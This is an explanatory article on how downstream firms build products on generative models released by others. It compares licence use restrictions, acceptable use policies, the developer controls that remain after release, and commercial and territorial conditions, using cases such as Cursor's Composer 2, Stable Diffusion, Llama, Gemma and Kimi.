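# Licences, use reviews and developer responsibility for released generative models

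## How a generative model ends up in someone else's product

A generative model is software that produces new text, images or computer code after training on a very large collection of examples. Training a capable model is expensive, so most firms that want a writing assistant, an image editor or a coding tool build it on a model that another organisation has trained and released. That organisation, the original developer, may never deal with the people who use the finished product. Some of these products do harm, which original developers try to limit through licence terms and reviews of proposed uses. Some also monitor products after launch and suspend those that break the rules. Lawyers, philosophers and developers disagree about how well these measures work and how much of the remaining harm an original developer should answer for.

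How a generative model ends up in someone else's product depends heavily on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two text models took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Although weights are expensive to produce, copying them costs very little, and whoever has the file can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

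The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. A firm might fine-tune a general model on its own customer correspondence so that it replies in the firm's style. Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to uses its developer did not want. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported that the models could write propaganda for each position.

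The original developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers and lets customers send requests through an API, a programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the model is open-weight, whatever its licence. Fine-tuning is possible in both cases. Customers of OpenAI's first API (2020) could already train the model on their own examples, but only on OpenAI's service and without receiving the weights.

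A firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines or pay another organisation to supply and run the infrastructure. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call these local and managed hosting. They calculate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A firm may well choose managed hosting for this reason and use the model through an API, as it would a closed model, but the company providing the API need not be the one that made the model.

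### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model. Two months later Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, launched its Composer 2 model in that editor. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

Cursor first compared candidate base models on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how much they would cost to run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights, and trained it further on a large body of data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in copies of the Cursor working environment and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned a reward. Cursor also used rewards and penalties unrelated to whether the code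 was correct. For example, it rewarded a good communication style and penalised the model for making to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's in-house benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 when Cursor tested both. The scores were much closer on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5. Still, the gains on the first two tests are large enough that a safety assessment of Kimi K2.5 may not be a reliable guide to Composer 2.

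A third company, Fireworks AI, ran the model on its hardware during the reinforcement learning. As training went on, Cursor uploaded its changes to shared storage, and Fireworks's machines in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the current version, which combined the work of two developers.

Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement, so programmers who opened the editor saw none of this. Accounts differ on how the connection came out. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model themselves. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. In a statement that Willison (2026)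 reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor had accessed the model through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". The use was therefore licensed, but if The Decoder's account is right, people at the original developer had to examine a finished product to establish what was in it.

The case contains most of the actors that matter, and they differ in what they can see and change.

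Moonshot, the original developer, chose the training data and shaped Kimi K2.5's behaviour at release. It can publish a better version, but it cannot change copies that others already hold, and it sees the prompts and outputs from those copies only if a partner passes them on.

A model host is a site that stores and distributes models made by others. The largest, Hugging Face, had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). A host can count downloads and take a listing down, but it does not see what happens on the downloader's machine. The number of altered versions is another difficulty. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

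A hosting company or cloud provider runs the model on its own machines, as Fireworks did. Requests pass through its systems, so it can inspect them if its contracts allow it. It can also stop serving a customer.

Cursor was both the fine-tuner and the downstream developer, the firm that adapts a model or builds it into a product. The two roles can also belong to different firms. A downstream developer writes the instructions sent with every request and decides which tools the model may use. Composer 2, for example, can edit files, run commands and search the web. The downstream developer is also best placed to know who its customers are.

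The end user controls little beyond the request. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide the layers between the user and the model, including content filters, so a user may blame or credit the model for something the product added.

If Cursor had built on a hosted model, the original developer would have handled every request. Cursor reports that when it ran OpenAI's hosted models through Terminal-Bench for comparison, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks given to GPT-5.4 and three of those given to GPT-5.3 Codex, even though these were benchmark exercises from a software company. Cursor had to score the blocked tasks as zero.

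A generative model may not have a single, clear original developer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich as the leaders of the work on that image generator, with support from two research communities and Stability AI's own team. Anyone who wants to hold the original developer to account would first have to decide which of these people or groups qualifies.

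### Licences, terms of service and acceptable use policies

A licence is permission from someone with rights in a model's weights to copy, change or pass them on, subject to conditions. Because the permission covers the weights, it matters most when they leave the developer's hands, and some licensors require the conditions to be passed on with them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that anyone who distributes Stable Diffusion must include its licence, and anyone who runs a service on the model must make the licence available to end users.

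Terms of service are a contract between a provider and a customer about the use of a running service. The provider can enforce them by closing the customer's account without going to court, a remedy that a licensor of downloadable weights lacks.

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of forbidden uses, such as harassment or spam. It binds someone only when a licence or contract makes compliance a condition.

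Real releases combine these documents. OpenAI offers the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use as long as certain notices are kept. It also publishes a separate usage policy. Because Apache 2.0 doesn't list forbidden uses, the policy's force depends on whether the downloader has agreed to it in some other way. Distributors can add their own terms. NVIDIA's catalogue lists gpt-oss-120b with the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement as the governing terms and mentions Apache 2.0 under "additional information". A developer who takes the model from there has two licences to reconcile.

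### What the original developer can still do after release

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the decisive boundary at the moment when weights become publicly downloadable. After that, the developer can no longer update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models and that it would have no way to add safeguards or withdraw access.

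A developer can take a middle course and give the weights only to applicants who sign an agreement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this gated release as a way to vet each user once, but says that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or redistribution.

| Can the original developer… | Hosted model | Gated weights | Open download |
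|---|---|---|---|
| refuse a customer? | Yes, at any time | Once, before the download | No |
| filter outputs? | Yes, and it can update the filter | Only with a filter the recipient can remove | Only with a filter the recipient can remove |
| watch traffic? | Yes | No | No |
| suspend an account? | Yes, and use stops | It can block new downloads; old copies still work | No |
| recall the model? | Yes | No | No |

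Stability AI packaged Stable Diffusion with a safety classifier that removed unwanted images by default. When it announced the classifier, it also told users that they could readily adjust the settings.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model abruptly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that others were using for many purposes. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison called the decision a strategic misstep that shook confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. By his account, misuse was not the reason. A developer that can cut off a harmful product can also cut off harmless ones for business reasons, which is one reason downstream firms like to hold the weights themselves.

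A developer has the control described in the hosted column only while the weights stay secret. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer whose weights leak is as unable to shut down other people's systems as one that published them. The column also lists abilities that a developer may or may not use. Traffic logs, for example, are useful only if someone examines them, and they do not show what a customer does with an output after it leaves the server.

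The open-download column leaves out what a developer can do before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes restrictions on fine-tuning as infeasible for open-weight models, so developers have to take precautions before they publish the weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content out of the training data. It also fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. Such a test informs the decision to publish a model, but it gives the developer no control over the products later built with it.

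### Three releases, 2019 to 2022

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* recounts that AI researchers normally published a model along with the paper about it, and that OpenAI departed from this practice in 2019 with GPT-2. It released the model in stages and looked for signs of misuse between them: a version with 124 million weights in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Within months, outsiders had built on the early versions, producing a public website for trying the model and DeepTabNine, an autocomplete tool for programmers. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the largest version could delay others but hardly give OpenAI lasting control. With GPT-3, in June 2020, the company kept the weights and sold access through an API to customers it had approved, partly so that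 it could respond to misuse. Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet were early users. That September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, which put a second large company between the model and the public. Stable Diffusion's weights, by contrast, were released publicly in August 2022. Anyone could download them and run the model on a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory, and the main limits on use were the licence terms.

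Commercial software now commonly includes open-weight models. In a 2026 developer survey published in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, although the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.

Any product built on someone else's model raises three questions: what the original developer can forbid in its terms, which harmful products its checks can catch before or after launch, and who is responsible for the harm that these measures don't prevent.

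## Licence clauses that forbid harmful uses

The licence for Stable Diffusion's weights, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is one of the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. The idea of a RAIL dates from 2018. A RAIL lets people reuse a model but includes use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid certain uses. "Open" distinguishes this licence from RAILs for research only or for proprietary products, and "M" means that it covers a model rather than source code or a finished application.

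McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, interviewed four developers who had released projects under licences that forbid harmful uses. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it, and standard software licences didn't address that worry. One said that drafting a licence was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it didn't have. This makes a ready-made licence like Stable Diffusion's attractive.

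### The Stable Diffusion licence

The licence gives everyone a free, worldwide and perpetual right to copy, alter, publish and pass on the model, together with any patent rights needed to do so. The copyright grant is also irrevocable. The patent grant ends if the licensee sues someone for patent infringement over the model, but no clause ends the whole licence for a person who generates forbidden images. Because the grant is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence, a licensor could argue that a forbidden use falls outside the permission, although the user would already have the file.

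Attachment A lists eleven forbidden uses. Licensees may not use the model to break any applicable law, to exploit or harm minors, to spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, or to generate personal information that could harm an individual. They may not "defame, disparage or otherwise harass" anyone. Two clauses forbid discrimination, one based on legally protected characteristics and the other on social behaviour and personality. Another forbids exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children, to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. The remaining three forbid using the model to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation, to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and to generate information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum. No clause deals specifically with sexual images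 of adults or with impersonation, so the licence would forbid a fake nude of an actor only if the image fell under a broader clause, such as the ones on harassment and illegal use.

To keep these restrictions in force when the model changes hands, a flow-down clause requires anyone who distributes the model, or an altered version of it, to include the restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision", notify recipients and give them a copy of the licence. Distribution includes running the model as an online service. If a photo-editing company fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and sells access through a website, it can write its own terms on most matters, but its contract with customers must include all eleven restrictions. The same duty applies to a model trained on Stable Diffusion's outputs to perform similarly, because the licence counts it as a derivative.

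The licensor claims no rights in the pictures, but the user is accountable for each output and its "subsequent uses", none of which may break the licence. A user who makes a harmless portrait breaches the licence if they later use it to harass the person it shows. A stranger who finds the portrait online and does the same has probably never agreed to the licence.

Section 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or modify its output electronically. Licensees must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The licensor usually can't reach copies on other people's computers, so the right has little practical effect on them.

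The final sections provide the model "as is" and exclude the contributors' liability to the licensee, except where the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A redistributor that offers its customers a warranty must protect the original contributors against any claims that result. The exclusion governs claims by people who accepted the licence, so it probably does not bind the actor in the fake nude, who never accepted it.

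### BLOOM, Llama and Gemma

Three months before Stable Diffusion's release, BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, had used almost the same text in the licence for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. Two of the thirteen uses BLOOM's licence forbids are not in Stable Diffusion's list: impersonating others and publishing machine-generated text without clearly stating that a machine produced it. In yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a researcher objected that the labelling rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

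Meta's Llama models have a custom licence. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and it makes the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. The policy is longer than Stable Diffusion's list and more specific in places. It covers malware, spam, fake reviews, illegal drugs and content about eating disorders. It also forbids any attempt to remove the model's safety measures, a clause that the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't have.

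Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its Gemma models before Gemma 4, are closer to the RAIL texts. Like those texts, they require anyone who passes on the model to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision", and they reserve a right to restrict use remotely. The forbidden uses are listed separately in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google may update "from time to time". The list could therefore change after a company launched a product built on one of these models, whereas Stable Diffusion's list is fixed in the licence text.

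| | Stable Diffusion | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the forbidden uses are | Attachment to the licence | Separate policy, incorporated by reference | Separate policy, incorporated by reference; Google may update it |
| Passing the model on | Restrictions must go into the next contract | Recipients must get the licence; licensees may not allow others to break the policy | Restrictions must go into the next contract |
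| Outputs | Licensor claims no rights; user is accountable | Licensee assumes the risks of using them | Google claims no rights; users are solely responsible |
| Remote restriction | Yes, for use that violates the licence | No such clause | Yes, for use that Google "reasonably believes" violates the terms |
| Ending the licence for misuse | No such clause | Meta may terminate; licensee must delete the model | Google may terminate; licensee must delete the model and derivatives |
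| Claims by third parties | Licensee indemnifies contributors only for warranties or liabilities it takes on | Licensee indemnifies Meta for claims arising from its use | No indemnity clause |

The Llama indemnity matters most to a downstream developer. If someone harmed by a customer's use of a product built on Llama 4 sues Meta, the product's developer has promised to cover the claim. A small developer may not have the money to do so, but the clause shows that Meta intends developers to bear the cost.

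The lists also differ on what a legitimate business may do. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids medical advice, even from a hospital. Meta and Google forbid only the unlicensed practice of medicine and other professions, so that clause would not stop a clinic with qualified staff from building on Llama or Gemma. Google bans sexually explicit content unless it serves a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose, while Meta bans sexual solicitation, exploitation and violence but not pornography in general. Of the four developers, only Meta forbids military use by name.

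Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found similar variety when he compared 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. Most policies covered violence, fraud, harassment, deception and malware. OpenAI and Anthropic banned political campaigning, while Google and Meta did not. Eight of the 30 ruled out legal, medical or financial advice. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had a handful of prohibitions for Falcon 180B, while Stability AI had more than 45. Developers can also use these policies to forbid political dissent. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, banned content "subverting state power" or damaging the state's honour, in language that closely follows Chinese regulatory guidance.

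### A permissive licence with a separate policy

Some developers release a model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which doesn't restrict use, and publish a separate acceptable use policy. If the licence doesn't incorporate the policy, it can permit a downstream developer to do something the policy forbids.

Alibaba's Qwen models are the largest example. Most have an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also states in *Model Governance* that Qwen "must not be used to cause harm", and publishes a usage policy for the models on a separate website. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face) refer to that policy.

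A debt-collection firm might build an aggressive but lawful messaging service on a Qwen model. If Alibaba objected that the service causes harm, the firm could answer that Apache 2.0 let it use the model for any purpose and that the download included no mention of other rules. Chae and colleagues think the firm would have the stronger argument. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, and its list of conditions on redistribution is complete, which leaves no room for a separate ban. They add that a policy outside the licence binds users only if they agree to it, and that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

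The conflict is much smaller for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and only requires users to comply with applicable law, which they have to do anyway. A binding version would let OpenAI treat a crime committed with the model as a breach of contract as well.

Distributors can add to the confusion. One entry in NVIDIA's model catalogue lists NVIDIA's own licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma prohibited use policy. A downstream developer would have to work out whether the Gemma restrictions still apply when Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, is also listed.

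Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching an acceptable use policy as an exhibit. This would remove the contradiction, but the licence would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because the standard definition rules out restrictions on fields of use. A developer therefore can't have both the open-source label and the restrictions in one document, which may be why the awkward pairing persists.

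### How common the restrictions are

RAILs spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with such licences on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of licensed models, and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24%. Image generators accounted for much of this growth, because many people were adapting Stable Diffusion. RAILs were less prominent by downloads, ranking fourth behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

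In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report a later count of 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. The paper describes adoption as increasing. The number of models with use restrictions had nearly doubled since the earlier count, to about 78,000 (12.1% of 650,000), but their share of licensed models had halved. The real fall in share may be steeper, because the later study treats all licences with use restrictions as RAILs, whereas the earlier one counted more than 3,500 models under the Llama 2 licence separately.

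Neither figure measures how many developers chose to impose restrictions. Anyone who publishes an altered version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so one popular release can account for thousands of restricted models.

McDuff and colleagues also studied deliberate choices in their 2025 paper. They ran a website that generates a licence from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones, and analysed the 308 licences that people made with it between March 2024 and May 2025. Research-only licences were the most popular type. About half of the users customised the clauses, and they tended to add more restrictions for models than for source code. Clauses against deception and disinformation were among the most popular, while clauses on warfare and physical injury were among the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users found it hard to imagine how a text generator could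 injure someone. Visitors to the site had already decided they wanted use restrictions, so we can't infer from their choices what developers in general prefer.

In January 2026, Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 85% had an explicit licence, 61.4% had a permissive one, and only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. The last figure excludes Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because their model cards don't mention Qwen's policy. Including them would raise the figure to about 40%, but downloaders might never see the policy for about half of those models.

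The audit also treats Gemma's policy as a separate document alongside a standard licence. But Google's terms for the models before Gemma 4 incorporate the policy by reference, as Meta's do, so Gemma belonged at the time with the models whose policies were binding.

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma models to have that licence. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), says the change is meant to let developers build "however they see fit", without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", and doesn't discuss misuse. Firms that fine-tune Gemma 4 don't have to pass Google's restrictions on to their customers, as they still must with earlier Gemma models.

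DeepSeek moved in the same direction earlier. McDuff and colleagues report that its V3 model had use restrictions and that the later R1 has an MIT licence. Chae and colleagues instead report that DeepSeek keeps its own restrictive agreement for all models except distilled ones, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. R1 isn't a distilled model, so the two accounts conflict. McDuff and colleagues' account of R1 is safer to rely on because they cite its licence file directly.

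Developers haven't all moved in the same direction. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back to a RAIL. Alibaba now uses different licences within a single generation of models. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the 27-billion-weight version has an Apache 2.0 licence, while the 2.4-trillion-weight version has a custom one with commercial conditions. Llama 4 kept its acceptable use policy. Still, a downstream developer who dislikes use restrictions can now choose among strong models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek that have none in the licence. This weakens the restrictions that remain, since a firm that objects to Meta's policy can build on another model.

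### Vague terms

A use restriction is most useful when a downstream developer can tell in advance whether a product breaks it. Several clauses in Stable Diffusion's licence fail this test. The discrimination clauses cover any use that "has the effect of" discriminating, whatever the user intended, so a recruitment agency that illustrates its adverts with generated pictures, nearly all of young men, might be in breach without knowing it. The clause on justice and policing gives crime prediction as its example, but its wording would also cover a defence lawyer who generates a picture of a street corner to show a jury. The ban on uses that "disparage" others could cover most political cartoons.

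Clauses that depend on the user's purpose can be hard to enforce. To show that someone spread false information "with the purpose of harming others", the licensor would need evidence of intent, which a picture alone rarely provides.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. A developer releasing a general-purpose model can't foresee every product, and broad wording lets one clause cover misuses that nobody had thought of. Klyman similarly argues that clauses referring to the law keep a policy current as laws change. Precise rules have problems too. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, once forbade customers to post its model's text automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The rule is clear, but it would stop a weather service with 101 readers and allow a scam aimed at 50 people.

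*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) criticises the licence for leaving unclear what result, between two extremes, its users are trying to achieve. Developers who choose it know that legal terms won't stop everyone, and they can't expect the "flawless moral dictatorship" of the attachment, but they also want to give abusers less comfort than an MIT licence would.

Use restrictions most plausibly work by deterrence. The explanation that accompanies the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes them as a deterrent even without active enforcement, because the licensor could always decide to act. Klyman also expects most companies to follow a clear policy despite gaps in enforcement, although no court had tested a RAIL's restrictions when he wrote. If this is right, the restrictions mainly affect law-abiding firms with legal departments, which are also the firms that vague wording is most likely to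 put off. Vague wording therefore does more harm than it might seem to, since it discourages careful companies from making useful products and barely affects the people the licence is meant to stop, such as scammers, who have no reason to read the restrictions.

Standard wording would help firms that combine several models, which otherwise have to check each licence's version of a restriction separately. In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but in different words. The researchers recommend a shared set of clauses from which developers can choose, with extra ones for fields such as medicine. A roboticist they interviewed needed a clause, missing from other licences, about physical damage to people and property.

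### Who decides, and the military exception

None of these licences sets up an independent body to decide whether a use is forbidden. Under the BigScience licence, the licensor chooses whether and how to enforce the restrictions. Google may restrict use if it reasonably believes there has been a violation, and Meta may terminate the licence of anyone in breach. A licensee who disagrees with Meta or Google can go to court in California, but few small developers will want to do that.

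Outsiders can learn little about how developers make these decisions. Klyman reports that researchers at Stanford examined ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published which uses they forbade, but only three disclosed how they enforced these bans, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. He also notes that a developer can negotiate a private contract that allows what its public policy forbids, so regulators and the public may believe that a use is banned when the developer has permitted it for a particular customer.

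Meta has publicly made exceptions to its ban on military use. Its policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Meta soon extended this to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Kaplan (2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

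Meta must have been waiving the military clause rather than interpreting it narrowly, because one of the uses Clegg announced is military on any reading. Scale AI, a data and software company, was adapting Llama for planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Another of his examples could be consistent with the policy. The clause comes under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", so perhaps it doesn't reach harmless work for an army, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could make repairs faster.

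A licensor is entitled to make such exceptions, since it can always grant extra permission to particular people. Clegg defended them by arguing that American models ought to become the global standard before Chinese ones did, and that armed forces could use Llama for tasks such as logistics and cyber defence. He and Kaplan both said that the countries involved were responsible for ethical and lawful use. Someone who accepts this reasoning may see the exceptions as a sensible correction to an overbroad ban, but the ban still looks absolute. The acceptable use policy for Llama 4, which Meta released five months after the first exception, repeats the military clause without mentioning any exempt country.

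A ban on all military use expresses a judgement about the activity and applies equally to every army. The exceptions instead let Meta choose which armed forces may use the model, partly on the advice of one government. Other developers have made different arrangements with US defence and intelligence agencies. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic, whose Claude models are not available for download, made them available to these agencies in 2024 through a platform built by Palantir and hosted by Amazon Web Services. Officials were to use Claude to review documents, find patterns in data and help with decisions.

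For downstream developers, the published policy is not a complete guide to what Meta allows. A French defence contractor and a Brazilian one would find the same ban in the Llama 4 policy. Of their two governments, only France's is on Meta's list, and neither firm could learn that from the licence.

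## Licence conditions on money, size and territory

A downstream developer that avoids every forbidden use can still have no right to sell its product, because many licences also set conditions on who may build a business on a model, based on the firm's revenue, number of users or where it operates. Original developers set these conditions mainly for commercial reasons, such as earning money from successful products or denying rivals a free model. The conditions can also help with oversight, because a firm that needs a paid licence has to tell the original developer who it is.

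### Non-commercial terms and revenue ceilings

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, lets people download its "dev" models for free but charges businesses that build products on them. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows a licensee to use a dev model only if it receives no direct or indirect payment as a result. A company can test the model internally but can't offer it to end users, so even a free trial of a photo app that uses the model would need a paid licence. The licence is undated, but it must be later than version 2.0, which the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* page lists for FLUX.2 dev, a model from November 2025.

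The terms are less clear about the pictures a dev model produces. One clause allows people to use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the licence expressly prohibits it. Another clause forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". A hobbyist who makes a picture for fun and later sells prints of it seems to have permission under one clause and to lack it under the other. Black Forest Labs probably means to allow the sale, since it spells the permission out. A cautious business could use the company's API instead, which comes with full commercial rights to every image, according to Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*

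A firm that wants to run a dev model itself can buy a licence. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised on 26 August 2026, apply to customers with a place of establishment in the EU. The customer pays a fee and must either filter out unlawful content or review images before releasing them. It must also report usage data, such as the number of images generated, and may not resell the model through an API. It must delete the model and any altered versions if Black Forest Labs tells it to. Commercial licences for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an earlier model, started at $999 a month when it came out, as The Decoder reported in *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]*. A dishonest customer could misreport its usage or keep the file, but Black Forest Labs still knows who its paying customers are and roughly how much they use the model, which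 a developer that gives its weights away usually doesn't know.

Stability AI (2024) lets businesses use its newer models for free under a Community License, last updated on 5 July 2024, if they register and their annual revenue from all sources, including affiliated companies, is no more than $1 million. A bakery with sales of $1.2 million that used one of these models to illustrate its menus would need a paid enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse. In its *License Update*, the company describes the free licence as suitable for individuals and small businesses, with no cap on the number of images they make.

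A firm loses its right to use the models on the date it grows past $1 million. It probably also has to delete any versions it has fine-tuned, even though it owns them under the licence. A start-up could therefore lose the models its product depends on just as the product begins to sell, unless it has negotiated an enterprise licence in time.

### User ceilings and attribution

Under the Llama 4 licence, which took effect on 5 April 2025, a company needs Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before that date. Because only that month counts, a start-up that reaches a billion users in 2027 can keep using Llama 4 without permission. Meta has used the 700 million figure since it released Llama 2 in July 2023 (Meta, 2023). Its *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause with its own release date, so a fast-growing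 company could be free to use one version but need permission for the next.

Moonshot AI applies its thresholds continuously. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added requirement. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The July 2026 licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository requires the same display with the new model's name. It also requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months.

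Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot presumably set it low on purpose, because it sells access to K3 itself and the clause forces competing sellers to negotiate. Even so, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot.

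Firms that use K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners are exempt from both conditions. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and K3's terms would let a company using a certified partner do the same, however many users it had. Users therefore can't rely on the display duty to learn which model a product uses.

Other developers require attribution from everyone. Any product containing Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama" on its website, interface or documentation, and Stability AI requires "Powered by Stability AI". Tencent's (2025) licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, only encourages a "Powered by" label, but it requires the firm behind a product to give its full legal name and state that Tencent does not endorse the product. Someone harmed by the product may find the firm's legal name more useful than the model's name.

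### Territorial exclusions

Under its acceptable use policy, Meta withholds the multimodal Llama 4 models, which accept pictures as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users are exempt, so a French company can use a product that an American company built on Llama 4 but can't build one itself. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

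Tencent's exclusion for HunyuanImage 3.0, released on 28 September 2025, covers more countries and also applies to the model's outputs. Licensees may not use the model or display its outputs in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A New York advertising agency could make a poster with the model and hang it in Times Square but not in Paris. Putting the poster on a website that Parisians can open would arguably break the licence too.

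The Chinese company MiniMax went further in August 2026, when the licence for its video generator, H3, excluded the United States as well as the territories on Tencent's list. Shinku quoted the licence's definition of excluded territories to other users in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. MiniMax explains in *Q&A About License* that regulation of video generators is more complex and changes faster than regulation of text or code models.

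These exclusions probably do more to limit the developer's legal exposure than to prevent harm. Someone in Seoul who ignores the licence can still run the model, because the file is the same everywhere, but a law-abiding Korean firm has to choose another one.

### Bans on training rival models

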